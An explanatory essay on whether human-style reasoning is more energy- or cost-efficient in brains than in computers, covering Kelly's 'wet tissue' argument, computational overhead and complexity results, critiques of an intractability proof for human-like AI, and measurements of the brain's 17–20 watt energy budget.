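# Is human-style reasoning more efficient in a brain than in a computer, and would that limit AI?

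## What does it mean to say that a brain reasons more efficiently than a computer?

A brain reasons more efficiently than a computer if it uses less energy, time or some other resource to do the same piece of thinking. The human brain has a reputation for using little energy. It runs on about as much power as a dim light bulb, while a single modern artificial intelligence (AI) chip needs many times more. Some writers use this comparison to argue that machines will not overtake human beings, because computers would need far more resources than brains to do human reasoning, if they could do it at all.

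### The 2017 exchange

The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017) made a well-known version of the argument in *The AI Cargo Cult*, an essay for the magazine WIRED. He argued against the idea that computers will soon become smarter than people and take over. He held that it rests on five assumptions for which nobody has evidence, and he answered them with five "heresies". One assumption is that engineers can make human intelligence in silicon, the material of computer chips. Kelly's opposing heresy is: "Emulation of human thinking in other media will be constrained by cost." Emulating a brain means running a model of its processes on another machine, in enough detail to reproduce its behaviour.

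Kelly starts from the Church-Turing thesis, a principle of computation theory that he takes to mean that all computers can imitate one another given unlimited time and memory. Because real machines have limited time and memory, he reasons that two systems built on very different platforms will never be equivalent in real time, and that the only way to get the same kind of thinking is to run it on the same kind of matter. He also claims that very human-like thought needs "very human-like wet tissue". Engineers might one day grow such tissue, but producing a human being, which takes nine months, would make more sense the closer the tissue came to the real thing.

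*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, a reply by the blogger Kaura, is useful mainly for its concessions. Kaura grants that humans may do human reasoning, if it is defined concretely enough, more efficiently than a silicon computer ever could. A computer that copied a literal brain, with all its noise and redundancy, would probably waste resources, but Kaura doubts the waste would be ruinous, because nobody needs a copy that is perfect down to the lowest level.

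Kaura thinks none of this protects anybody. A dangerous machine has to get things done, which requires drawing inferences from information about the physical world and choosing actions that serve a goal. Kaura sees no theoretical or practical reason why a computer built for that purpose should be bad at it or need vast resources. Even if a machine did have to think as humans do, which is unlikely, better hardware might more than make up for the inefficiency.

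Kelly and Kaura disagree less than they seem to. Kelly calls the pocket calculator "a genius in math" and expects machines to exceed people in many dimensions. In a later memo on his blog, The Technium's *Artificial Intelligences, So Far* (2025), he says the chief benefit of AI systems is that they don't think like humans. But he denies that any one machine will do everything better than people do, mainly because he thinks there are trade-offs between skills, which have little to do with the cost of emulation. Their disagreement over cost is narrow. Kelly lists human intelligence in silicon among the things that the superhuman scenario depends on, and Kaura says it doesn't belong there.

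### Which resource?

Efficiency is useful output per unit of some resource, so a claim about efficiency has no definite meaning until someone names the resource. Neither writer settles on one. Kelly's argument begins with time and memory and ends with money, and Kaura mostly speaks of resources in general. The candidates here are energy, time, money, space and data, and the choice can change whether the brain or the computer is more efficient. For example, a pocket calculator does a single long multiplication faster than a brain, but it costs more because someone has to buy it.

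The brain is famous for its energy efficiency. A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of energy use equal to one joule per second. *More than MACs* (2025), a paper on chips that borrow features of the brain, gives the usual figures of about 20 watts for a human brain and hundreds of watts for an NVIDIA H100, a widely used AI chip. According to the same paper, this comparison leaves out how much work each does per second. Suppose a 500-watt chip writes a summary in two seconds and a person takes ten minutes. The chip uses 1,000 joules and the person's brain uses 12,000. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show that a brain can run at a lower wattage than a chip and still use more energy on a task because it takes longer.

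Engineers can measure a computer's work in floating-point operations, or FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that people often use FLOPs to measure the amount of computing behind an AI model. The unit suits brains poorly because they don't perform such operations. Any figure for the brain in FLOPs is an estimate of what a computer would need to match it.

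Comparing energy efficiency also requires deciding which energy to count. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026), a paper on how to define the energy efficiency of an intelligent system, argues that comparisons are meaningful only when they state what they include and how they count it. A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, uses energy in two stages. Developers first train it on a huge amount of text. *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026) describes training as adjusting the model's parameters, often billions or trillions of numbers, until they encode the statistical regularities of language. For the largest models this takes several months of continuous operation. In the second stage, called inference, the trained model takes in new text and produces an answer by predicting one small piece of text after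 another. Training happens once, but inference uses energy every time somebody asks a question. The energy per answer therefore depends on whether it includes a share of the training energy and, if so, on how many answers the model eventually gives.

The same choice arises for people. Kelly counts only the nine months before birth, but a newborn can't do the reasoning that the argument is about. If the comparison includes a machine's months of training, it should also include a person's years of upbringing and schooling. Efficiency can also be measured by how much experience each learner needs to reach a given skill, regardless of the electricity used, or by physical space, of which a brain needs far less than a data centre.

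### Three claims about cost and capability

Even with the resource fixed, "brains reason more efficiently than computers" can mean quite different things, and arguments in this area often slide from one to another. Three claims need separate names:

1. The copying claim: reproducing the brain's own process costs more in silicon than in a brain.
2. The answers claim: reaching the same answers, by any process at all, costs more in silicon than in a brain.
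3. The ceiling claim: a machine cannot exceed human capability.

The copying claim concerns human-style reasoning, meaning reasoning that uses the same kind of process as a human brain. In rough terms, when a neuron (a nerve cell) fires, the voltage across its membrane briefly reverses. This pulse, called a spike, travels along the cell's output fibre at up to several hundred miles per hour, according to BrainFacts' *Neuron Conversations* (2012), an explainer from the Society for Neuroscience. The fibre ends at a synapse, the junction with the next cell, which the Dana Foundation's *How does the brain work* describes as a small gap. The spike releases chemicals that cross the gap and make the next cell more or less likely to fire. A computer that copied human-style reasoning would have to calculate these events, or a simplified version of them, whereas in a brain they simply happen, so people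 understandably expect copying to take a lot of computation.

The answers claim is much broader, because it covers every possible method. A large language model learns from text that humans wrote, and its answers often read like a human's, but its builders did not design it to reproduce the spikes and synapses of a brain. It is a non-imitative system, meaning that it may reach the same answer as a person but does so by a different process. If such a system uses less energy than a person's brain on some piece of reasoning, the answers claim is false for that piece of reasoning and that resource, but the copying claim could still be true.

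Arithmetic shows that the copying claim can be true while the answers claim is false. Multiplying two ten-digit numbers by copying a brain would mean simulating the neurons of a person working with pencil and paper, which would take an enormous amount of computation. A pocket calculator gets the same product using a small battery. The answers claim follows from the copying claim only if no process on a computer can reach the answers more efficiently than a copy of the brain would. That premise is false for multiplication. It is more plausible when the answer depends on how a particular person would react to something, since the only dependable way to predict a mind may be to run something very like it. Most of what people call reasoning falls somewhere between these two cases, and only evidence about particular tasks can show where.

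One of Kelly's own examples counts against the premise. He points out that engineers who wanted to fly took their inspiration from flapping wings but ended up with propellers and a wide fixed wing. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* (2021) uses the same comparison to argue that evolution typically makes things complex and efficient, even where a simple, inefficient design would serve human purposes almost as well. On this view, we should expect the brain to be efficient whether or not a simple design for a powerful thinking machine exists, so the brain's efficiency is almost no evidence of how hard such a machine is to build. This seems right, though it only removes a reason to think that powerful AI is difficult and gives no reason to think that it is easy. The essay describes its opinions as strong but lightly held.

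The ceiling claim is about what a machine can do, whereas the copying and answers claims are about the resources it needs. Taken literally, the ceiling claim is already false, because a calculator is better than everyone at arithmetic. Its defenders must mean something broader, such as Kelly's view that no single machine will do better than people at everything. Even then, inefficiency would limit what a machine can do only if people could not supply or pay for the resources it needs. Suppose a computer needed a thousand times the brain's power to do the same reasoning. It would draw 20 kilowatts, which a building can handle but a human skull could not. At ten cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity would cost two dollars an hour, not counting the price of the hardware.

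An argument from the answers claim to the ceiling claim therefore needs two more premises, that the extra cost is more than anybody can or will pay and that this will remain true as chips and methods improve. An argument from the copying claim also needs the premise that a machine can surpass people only by reasoning in the human style. Kaura identifies and rejects this assumption.

*Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on gwern.net, similarly criticizes a related argument, that AI systems will stay weak because many problems need steeply more computing as they get larger. The essay says this argument depends on many questionable premises and does not account for the option of adding resources or for constant factors, which are fixed multiples such as the gain from a faster chip. It says the argument also does not account for the disproportionate return that a small advantage in intelligence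 can bring, as when a slightly better chess player wins most of the games.

The sceptic still has a point, because a computation that needed more energy than the whole world produces would be impossible in practice, even if it were possible in principle. The size of the efficiency gap therefore matters a great deal. A machine a thousand times less efficient than a brain would be inconvenient but usable, while one a billion billion times less efficient would never run.

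### Today's computers and any computer

Kaura's concession contains the word "ever", and so, in effect, does Kelly's claim about wet tissue. That word changes what counts as evidence.

Showing that a brain is more efficient than today's computers means choosing a task, a machine and a resource, and measuring. The result may change as computers do. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026), for instance, estimates that the brain does roughly 30 to 3,000 times as much computation per joule as current AI hardware in sustained use, but it treats the comparison as qualitative because its figures for brains and chips are in different units. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) offers a reason for the brain's lead. An ordinary computer uses far more energy to move data between memory and processor than to do the arithmetic, while a brain's neurons and synapses both store information and compute with it. That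 energy use comes from one way of building computers, and the same paper describes others, including chips such as Intel's Loihi 2, which compute only when a spike arrives, and proposals to put memory and processing together in three-dimensional stacks.

Prices also change. In The Technium's *Most Improbable Agent of You* (2026), Kelly, who admires the brain as a supercomputer running on 25 watts, now expects the cost of a given AI capability to halve every six to seven months. At that rate, a computer that cost a thousand times as much as a brain to do the same reasoning would cost about the same in five or six years. The rate may not hold, and a fall in price is not the same as a fall in energy use, but the brain's lead over this year's computers is a poor basis for a claim about all computers.

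The claim that a brain is more efficient than any computer covers machines that nobody has built, so measurements of existing machines can't establish it. It needs a law of physics, a mathematical proof, or a good argument that some obstacle will stop every attempt to build a more efficient machine. At first sight, physics suggests the opposite. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* puts the brain about a million times short of the Landauer limit, the least energy that a device must give off as heat when it erases one bit of information. That leaves a lot of room for a machine to do better than a brain. But the limit doesn't show how to build one, and *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* calls limits of this sort conceptual yardsticks, far beyond current hardware. Kelly's claim about wet tissue also covers any computer, and he supports it with his argument about universal computation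 rather than with measurements.

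## Does universal computation mean a computer can copy human thought at a bearable cost?

Kelly's claim that human-like thought needs wet tissue starts from the Church-Turing thesis, which the logicians Alonzo Church and Alan Turing reached independently in 1936. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, the philosophers Landgrebe and Smith (2026) state the thesis as the claim that a Turing machine can compute any function that an idealized person could compute by following a mechanical procedure. A Turing machine is an imaginary device that reads and writes symbols on an endless tape, one square at a time, according to a finite list of rules. Turing showed that a single "universal" machine can imitate any other if its tape begins with a description of that machine. An ordinary computer is universal in this sense, except that its memory is finite.

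The thesis puts no limit on how many steps or how much tape a machine uses, so a machine that took a trillion years to reproduce one human thought would still satisfy it. The thesis is also about people following procedures, not about brains as physical objects, so applying it to brains requires assuming that the brain's physical behaviour is computable. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle of this kind, that a universal computing machine can perfectly simulate every finite physical system. Landgrebe and Smith describe this principle as a conjecture about physics rather than a theorem.

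### How much overhead does imitation add?

Overhead is the extra time, memory or energy that one kind of machine needs to imitate another. In a textbook example of large overhead, a Turing machine with two tapes, each with its own reading head, finishes a job in T steps. A one-tape machine can imitate it by storing the contents of both tapes on its own tape, with marks to show where the two heads would be. To imitate one step, it has to sweep along the used part of the tape, find the marks and make the changes. The used part can grow to roughly T squares, so each imitated step may take about T steps and the whole job about T².

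If both machines take a billion steps per second, a million-step job takes the two-tape machine a thousandth of a second and the one-tape machine about 17 minutes. A job that takes the two-tape machine one second takes the one-tape machine about 32 years. Better programming can't always prevent this slowdown. Mathematicians have proved that a one-tape machine needs a number of steps proportional to the square of a string's length to check whether the string reads the same in both directions, while a two-tape machine can do it in a number of steps proportional to the length.

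So Kelly is right that imitation that is possible in principle can be terribly slow in practice. Still, computer scientists regard T² as mild. It is a polynomial overhead, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of T. Exponential overhead, such as 2 to the power T, is far worse because the number of steps doubles with every extra step in the original computation. For T = 100, at a billion steps per second, an imitation that needs T² steps (10,000) takes a hundred-thousandth of a second, while one that needs 2 to the power T steps would take about 40 trillion years.

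The computer scientist Scott Aaronson made this distinction the centre of his 2011 essay *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. One of his examples is a machine that converses by looking up a reply to the whole conversation so far in a table. Such a table is possible in principle, but its size grows exponentially with the length of the conversation. A vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10^300 strings of 100 words, while the observable universe has about 10^80 atoms. Aaronson's point supports Kelly's complaint about arguments that ignore time and memory. It also raises the question of which kind of overhead copying a brain would involve.

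According to the extended Church-Turing thesis, a Turing machine, perhaps with the ability to toss coins, can simulate any reasonable physical machine with at most polynomial overhead. Nobody has proved the thesis, and most experts think quantum computers are an exception. To track the full state of n qubits, the units of information in a quantum computer, an ordinary computer has to store up to 2^n numbers. That is about a million billion numbers for 50 qubits, and more numbers than there are atoms in the observable universe for 300. There may be shortcuts that nobody has found, so the exponential gap is well supported but unproven. As Landgrebe and Smith explain, Deutsch responded by making the universal machine in his principle a quantum computer.

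### What if the brain uses quantum or uncomputable processes?

All chemistry is quantum mechanical, including the chemistry of brains and computer chips, but that alone doesn't make either of them a quantum computer. The brain would be an exception to the extended thesis only if its thinking depended on delicate quantum states spread over many particles. An ordinary computer might then need exponential time to copy it. If so, the copying claim would be true of every ordinary computer, however much chips improved. Kelly's conclusion still wouldn't follow, because a large enough quantum computer, which isn't made of wet tissue, should be able to copy the brain with polynomial overhead.

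The physicist Roger Penrose has defended a more radical view, that human understanding involves something no Turing machine can compute. A standard quantum computer wouldn't help, because it is faster at some tasks but can't compute anything a Turing machine can't. Penrose argues from Gödel's incompleteness theorem, under which any consistent formal system with enough arithmetic contains a true statement it cannot prove. He says human mathematicians can see that the statement is true, so their understanding can't be the working of any such system. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Michael Guerzhoy, 2026), a survey that sorts sceptical arguments by the type of computational limit they assert, classes this as a claim of uncomputability. Guerzhoy adds that, for Penrose, thought may still be a computation of some sort, but not one a Turing machine could carry out.

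Most logicians reject the argument because a mathematician can see that the unprovable statement is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and nobody knows this about a system as complicated as their own mind. People often hold contradictory beliefs. The physical half of the proposal, which Penrose developed with the anaesthesiologist Stuart Hameroff, places the quantum states in microtubules, protein tubes inside cells. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that such states would last 10^-13 seconds or less, while neurons work on a scale of thousandths of a second. Hameroff and colleagues calculated times hundreds of millions of times longer, but these were still mostly shorter than a neuron's spike. The idea remains a minority view. If it is correct, no computer could run a faithful copy of a human mind, though a computer might still prove the same theorems by other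 means.

### Copying a brain neuron by neuron

If the brain is neither a quantum computer nor something stranger, the overhead of copying it is easy to describe. A simulation that works neuron by neuron divides time into short intervals and, in each interval, updates every neuron and every synapse. There are far more synapses than neurons, so the synapses account for most of the work. The total is roughly

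operations = c × S × t

where S is the number of synapses, t is the length of brain activity in seconds, and c is the number of operations needed for one synapse over one second.

Suppose the simulation updates each synapse a thousand times per second and uses ten operations per update, so that c is 10,000. A million synapses then take 10 billion operations per simulated second. Doubling either the number of synapses or the simulated time doubles the work. A computer can go straight to the part of its memory that stores a given synapse, so it avoids the one-tape machine's repeated sweeping. This count leaves out the delays from passing spikes between thousands of chips, which can be serious but don't make the running time grow exponentially.

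This answers one version of the sceptical argument. Kaura, in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*, takes Kelly to mean that only a biological brain could do human reasoning with resources that grow polynomially. If a neuron-by-neuron model is good enough, that claim is false, since the resources grow in direct proportion to brain size and time. But the model could still need too many resources to be practical, because the amount needed for a brain of human size depends on the constant c.

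The value of c depends on how much detail the copy needs, and published estimates differ by many factors of ten. Copying every particle would be hopeless. Landgrebe and Smith estimate that a brain has roughly 10^26 interacting particles. If a computer updated each one every 10^-15 seconds of simulated time, a common interval in molecular simulations, one second of thought would take 10^41 updates. A supercomputer doing 10^18 updates per second would need about three million billion years.

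Landgrebe and Smith think artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the general abilities of a human being, is impossible because nobody can obtain the model that the computer would have to run. They say the brain is a complex system in constant exchange with its surroundings, and scientists have neither its equations nor any way to measure its starting state. They say their objection isn't about speed or hardware, and they accept that a computer could run the brain's dynamics if somebody knew them. But even an exact simulation, they say, would reproduce only one possible course of events and would not predict an open environment.

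Getting the model is difficult, and that would be an obstacle to emulation even with unlimited computing power. But the figure of 10^26 particles matters only if a copy has to be exact down to the quantum state. That seems unnecessary, because a person's mind survives fevers and coffee, which disturb an enormous number of particles. The point about one course of events seems weaker still. A human life is also one course of events, and people don't predict open environments very well either. A simulation that reproduced one possible course of a person's thinking would already have done the copying that is claimed to take so much computation.

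### From real time to wet tissue

Kelly's argument, which also appears on his blog The Technium as *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, starts from a true premise about the limits of real computers. He then claims that systems on "vastly different platforms won't be equivalent in real time", which is ambiguous. It could mean that an imitating machine has to take several steps for each step of the original, which is usually true. It could also mean that the imitation always runs slower, which is false because the imitating machine's steps may be much faster.

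The Commodore 64, a home computer that went on sale in 1982, had a processor that ran at about a million cycles per second. A modern processor runs at about three billion. Suppose an emulator, a program that imitates the old machine, spends 100 modern cycles on each old one. Even with that heavy overhead, it runs 30 times faster than the original, so programmers have to slow it down to keep the games playable. The same software behaves the same way on both machines, although their circuits and instructions are different.

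So Kelly can't conclude from differences between platforms that equivalent thinking needs an equivalent substrate (the physical material in which a process runs). Even if the imitation ran slower, it might still think in the same way, just as a person who takes twice as long over a crossword isn't using a different kind of thought. Slowness matters when there is a deadline, as in catching a ball or holding a conversation, and Kelly is right that real time can make a life-or-death difference. But this is a reason to want a fast enough machine, and Kelly would need a further argument to show that the machine has to be made of cells.

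The same passage also makes a more modest claim, that the material a computation runs on "greatly influences" what kind of cognition it can do well in real time. This seems right. Engineers working with silicon will tend to choose methods that suit it, and the resulting systems will probably think differently from people. But that doesn't support the claim that human-like thought requires tissue.

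Kelly's inference could still hold if c is very large. If each second of brain activity took so many operations that no affordable machine could ever keep up, then in practice only something very like a brain could do human-style reasoning in real time. Part of the Commodore example supports him here. The hobbyists behind the Visual 6502 project simulated a close relative of the Commodore's processor transistor by transistor. The chip has only a few thousand transistors, but their simulation in a web browser ran far slower than the original. Ordinary emulators are fast because the machine's designers documented its instruction set, a level of description that lets programmers ignore the transistors. Nobody designed the brain, and whether it has such a level is an open question. Kelly offers no estimate of c and no argument that every useful simplification must fail, so his step from different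 platforms to wet tissue remains unsupported.

### A claimed proof about learning from human behaviour

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (2024), van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, a group of cognitive scientists and computer scientists, try to prove a stronger claim than Kelly's. Kelly wrote about the computing resources needed to run human thought on a computer, whereas they address the resources needed to find the right program. They conclude that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition is intractable, meaning that it is possible in principle but the resources required become astronomical as the problem grows.

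They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who can draw as many samples as she has time for from a distribution D. Each sample pairs a situation with something a human being might do in it, and both are strings of zeros and ones. Her task, which they call AI-by-Learning, is to find a program, no longer than some limit K, that behaves in a human-like way. The standard is extremely low. For each situation s, some set of behaviours B_s is human-like, out of a larger set B of possible behaviours. The program must satisfy

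probability of a human-like behaviour ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

where |B_s|/|B| is the chance of success by random choice, n is the length of the string that describes the situation, and ε(n) is a small margin that must not shrink faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 4 of 1,024 behaviours are human-like, random choice succeeds 0.39 per cent of the time. With n = 100 and a margin of 1/n², a success rate of just over 0.40 per cent would do. Dr. Ingenia doesn't even have to find such a program every time, only with a probability that isn't negligible.

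She also has error-free data, may use any learning method, present or future, and is guaranteed that a suitable program exists. Van Rooij and colleagues also grant that human thought is a form of computation and that the program, once found, may run quickly. They reason that if the task is intractable under these conditions, it must be at least as hard for real engineers, who must use messy data from the internet.

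The proof works by contradiction and relies on a problem called Perfect-vs-Chance. A solver sees pairs, each made up of a string x and a single bit y. The solver is promised that either some short, fast program predicts y from x every time, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. The solver has to say which is true. This is hard because a simple hidden rule can produce bits that look random to anyone who doesn't know it. The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in 2022 that the problem is intractable.

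Suppose somebody had a fast method for AI-by-Learning. They could give it the pairs from a Perfect-vs-Chance problem, run it several times and test each resulting program on new pairs. If the best program did clearly better than chance, there must be a rule, and otherwise there is none. This would solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which is supposed to be impossible, so the fast method can't exist.

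The impossibility proof depends on an unproved assumption. Guerzhoy notes in his survey that arguments of this type rely on conjectures such as P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems have solutions a computer can check in polynomial time but cannot find in polynomial time. Arguments about learning also need a version of the conjecture for computers that make random choices. Most computer scientists believe both versions, and this assumption is not the proof's weak point.

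Guerzhoy (2024) argues in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the proof's weak point is the distribution D. In the informal description, D contains human behaviour, but in the proof it can be any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly. The contradiction arises only if the learning method also works on the pairs from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may have nothing to do with human behaviour. A method could be good at learning human behaviour and useless on those pairs, and then there would be no contradiction. On this account, the proof shows only that no fast method can learn every quickly computable rule from examples, which computer scientists have known since the 1980s.

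Guerzhoy shows the problem with the proof by applying it to other tasks. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so the same proof would show that computers can't learn to sort the photographs in ImageNet, a well-known collection of labelled pictures, which they learned to do years ago. It would also show that they can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones. A general problem can be intractable even when particular cases are easy, and real human behaviour is a particular case with a great deal of structure. For instance, people who play chess mostly make legal moves. Learning methods can also have built-in biases that suit the structure of their data, as the networks that first did well on ImageNet had for natural images.

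Repairing the proof would require a mathematical description of human behaviour and a demonstration that this particular distribution is hard to learn. One idea is that people can carry out any algorithm, including cryptographic ones whose results are designed to be unlearnable. Guerzhoy doubts it, because human working memory is small and people do long procedures on paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include the intermediate steps written on the paper. It is impossible if the data leave out something essential, such as a secret key, but we would learn little about the human mind from that. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown that human-like AI is achievable, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved it inevitable.

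This objection seems to defeat the theorem as a result about human cognition. Guerzhoy attributes to the original paper and to van Rooij the defence that D isn't completely arbitrary, because a computer must be able to sample from it quickly. But that condition allows vast numbers of distributions that look nothing like human behaviour. Guerzhoy's 2026 survey lists his critique as published that year in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper. *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in *Current Directions in Psychological Science*, still relies on the theorem to argue that present AI systems are "decoys" that cannot realistically scale up to human cognition.

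In the survey, Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures with human-level language. If producing such creatures is intractable for any physical process, then either P = NP or something exponentially unlikely happened on Earth. This counts against the broad conclusion that making human-level minds is intractable. It doesn't address the narrower claim about learning from samples of human behaviour, because evolution didn't use such samples.

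Even a repaired theorem would have limited scope. It defines success as agreement with what people do, so a program that gave the right answer where every human gives a wrong one would count as failing in that situation. Van Rooij and colleagues extend their conclusion to reasoning, language and problem-solving in general, but their formal task doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. A system that learns chess by playing against itself, or mathematics from a program that checks proofs, gets its feedback from the game's rules or the proof checker without needing samples of human behaviour. The theorem gives no lower bound on the resources needed to build such a system. It also doesn't estimate the resources needed to run an existing human-like program, which is what the copying claim is about.

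## How does the brain think on about 20 watts?

Nobody knows how much energy a computer would need to copy human thought, but physiologists have measured how much a brain uses. *The metabolic costs of cognition* (Jamadar, Behler and colleagues, 2025) puts it at about 17 watts, and other estimates go up to about 20. The brain makes up 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses 20 per cent of the body's energy at rest.

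### Measuring the brain's power

The brain gets almost all its energy by burning glucose, a sugar, with oxygen, so researchers can calculate its power from how much of either it uses. For oxygen, they compare the oxygen in the blood entering the brain with that in the blood leaving it. A typical adult brain takes up about 49 millilitres of oxygen a minute, and burning glucose releases about 21 joules for each millilitre of oxygen used, which comes to 17 watts. The brain also takes up about 77 milligrams of glucose a minute, which would provide 20 watts if the brain burned all of it completely. It doesn't quite do that, which is one reason estimates differ.

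To see where the brain uses energy, researchers inject a slightly altered, radioactive form of glucose. Cells take it up like ordinary glucose but can't finish breaking it down, so it stays inside them. A positron emission tomography (PET) scanner detects its radiation and shows which regions have taken up the most.

Hard thinking raises the brain's energy use surprisingly little. Jamadar and colleagues report that a demanding task raises the brain's glucose consumption by only about 5 per cent. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka (2025) reach a similar figure in their review, *Brains Are Expensive, but Cognition Is Often Cheap*. They find that a task can increase energy use in a particular region by up to 50 per cent, while other regions often become less active. The few studies that measured the whole brain's glucose use found anything from a 10 per cent rise to no significant change. A 5 per cent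 rise in the brain's energy use increases the whole body's by only 1 per cent.

According to Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka, laboratory measurements show that professional chess players don't use significantly more energy during a match than when they sit and rest. This contradicts the popular claim that players burn 6,000 kilocalories a day during tournaments. Players may well lose weight at tournaments, but stress is a more likely cause than thinking.

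The resting brain uses so much energy because it keeps the body running, the mind wanders, and most neurons go on firing at a low rate. Kondrakiewicz and Nawrocka cite an experiment in which neurons in the visual cortex of underfed mice fired as many spikes as before, but saved energy by controlling their resting voltage less tightly. In theory, according to Jamadar and colleagues, background activity also keeps neurons ready to respond, so a much quieter brain would use less energy but would be slow to start on a task.

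### What does one thought cost?

The brain therefore uses most of its energy whether or not a person is thinking hard. If a resting brain uses 17 watts, hard thinking adds about 0.85 watts. Over an hour, that comes to about 3,000 of the roughly 64,000 joules the brain uses, so the total is about 20 times the extra energy used for hard thinking.

This can change the result of a comparison. In the earlier illustration, a person's brain used 12,000 joules to write a summary in ten minutes and a chip used 1,000. Counting only the extra energy would reduce the brain's figure to about 600 joules.

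The right figure depends on the question. Counting only the extra energy used by a mental task makes sense for a person who would be awake anyway and is deciding whether to do a crossword. But if we want to know how much energy it takes to have a human reasoner at all, we should count the whole brain, and arguably the whole body, which uses about 100 watts at rest. We also can't treat the extra energy as all that reasoning takes, because some of the brain's baseline activity does useful mental work, such as strengthening memories. A fair comparison would treat computers the same way, since they also use power while idle.

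### Where the energy goes

Brain cells use the energy from glucose to make adenosine triphosphate (ATP), a molecule that powers most of the work inside a cell, and lose roughly half of that energy as heat. Much of the ATP goes to ion pumps, proteins in a neuron's membrane that push sodium out of the cell and pull potassium in. The pumps maintain a voltage across the membrane, often about −60 millivolts. In *Brain-inspired energy efficient technologies for next-generation artificial intelligence*, Chiel, Coggan and colleagues (2026) describe this voltage as the basis for a neuron's rapid response to its inputs.

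A neuron is a bit like a leaky boat with a bilge pump. Some ions (electrically charged atoms) leak through the membrane all the time, and many more flow through it during a spike or when a signal arrives at a synapse. The flow itself needs no ATP, but the pumps then have to reverse it. So the ion pumps are behind several of the items in an energy budget. For grey matter, the tissue that contains the cell bodies and most of the synapses, Jamadar and colleagues give the following shares, which add up to 101 because of rounding:

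| Use | Share of grey matter's energy |
|---|---|
| Transmitting signals across synapses | 49% |
| Maintaining the resting voltage | 20% |
| General upkeep of the cells | 11% |
| Spikes | 9% |
| Calcium flows that trigger the release of chemicals at synapses | 8% |
| Recycling those chemicals | 4% |

White matter consists mostly of axons, the long fibres that carry spikes between distant regions. It uses only 18 per cent of its energy for signalling and the rest to maintain resting voltages and keep the cells alive.

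These shares come from models that combine measurements of single cells with estimates of cell numbers and firing rates, so they are less certain than the total. Estimates of the share for spikes have varied a lot. An older budget for rodent grey matter put it at 47 per cent. *Updated Energy Budgets for Neural Computation in the Neocortex and Cerebellum* (2012) revised the earlier estimates after experiments showed that spikes in mammals use energy much more efficiently than researchers had assumed. Sterling and Laughlin's book chapter *Why a Bigger Brain?* (2015) still gives about 20 per cent for the whole brain.

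### Computing and communicating

A budget like this one doesn't separate the energy neurons use to work something out from the energy they use to send the result elsewhere. Levy and Calvert (2021), in *Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex*, try to separate the two. They define computation as what happens inside a neuron as it combines its inputs. Ions flow in at the active synapses and shift the cell's voltage until it is high enough to trigger a spike. Most of the energy used for computation goes to pumping those ions back out. Communication includes maintaining the axon, sending spikes along it and releasing chemicals at its far end.

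Levy and Calvert estimate how many neurons and synapses the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) has, how often they are active and how much ATP each event needs. They calculate that the cortex uses about 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for communication. The rest of the brain's 17 to 20 watts includes the heat lost in making ATP, the upkeep of cells and the energy used by other parts of the brain.

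They also use these figures to explain why cortical neurons have so many synapses. If sending a spike takes a lot of energy, a neuron should collect much information before it sends one, but collecting more also takes energy and time. They calculate that a neuron processes the most information per joule when it combines about 2,000 successful inputs for each spike, which is close to the number they derive from data.

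The figure of 35 depends heavily on definitions and assumptions. Levy and Calvert's first version (2020), *Computation in the human cerebral cortex uses less than 0.2 watts*, estimated that communication uses a little over 20 times as much energy as computation. Under an earlier definition, Levy, Berger and Fleidervish (2014) attributed 99.998 per cent of a neuron's energy use to communication, a ratio of about 50,000 to one. The figure of 35 is also hard to reconcile with the budget in the table. According to *Presynaptic stochasticity improves energy efficiency and helps alleviate the stability-plasticity dilemma*, most of the energy for synaptic transmission goes to reversing ion flows in the receiving cell. If those flows count as computation, and transmission uses half of grey matter's energy, computation can't be a tiny share of the total.

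I would not put much weight on the exact ratio of communication energy to computation energy, partly because the same current both delivers a message and carries out a step in a calculation. The low figure for computation also doesn't mean that a machine could do the cortex's work on 0.1 watts, because its parts would have to communicate too. According to Levy and Calvert, even this computation uses about a hundred million times the least energy that physics allows.

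### Firing slowly and sparsely

Chiel and colleagues note that neurons in the areas involved in learning, memory and decisions are mostly silent. This saves energy because a rare spike carries more information than a common one. Suppose we divide time into short intervals and a neuron fires in a fraction p of them, independently each time. The most information it can convey per interval, in bits, is

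H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A neuron that fires in half of all time intervals conveys 1 bit per interval, or 2 bits per spike. One that fires in 1 per cent of intervals conveys only 0.08 bits per interval, but 8 bits per spike.

A neuron conveys the most information per unit of energy when it fires rarely, but not extremely rarely, because it still needs energy when silent. For example, if an interval with a spike uses 100 units of energy and a silent interval uses 1, the neuron conveys 0.020 bits per unit when it fires in half the intervals, 0.049 when it fires in 3 per cent of them and 0.010 when it fires in 0.1 per cent.

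Another reason for real neurons to fire slowly, Sterling and Laughlin explain, is that higher rates need thicker axons. An axon's diameter increases in proportion to its firing rate, so doubling the rate quadruples the axon's volume, and its energy supply rises with the volume. They draw three rules from this: send only what is needed, send it at the lowest acceptable rate, and use as little wire as possible. As a result, each neuron conveys information slowly, and the brain has to use a great many of them at once.

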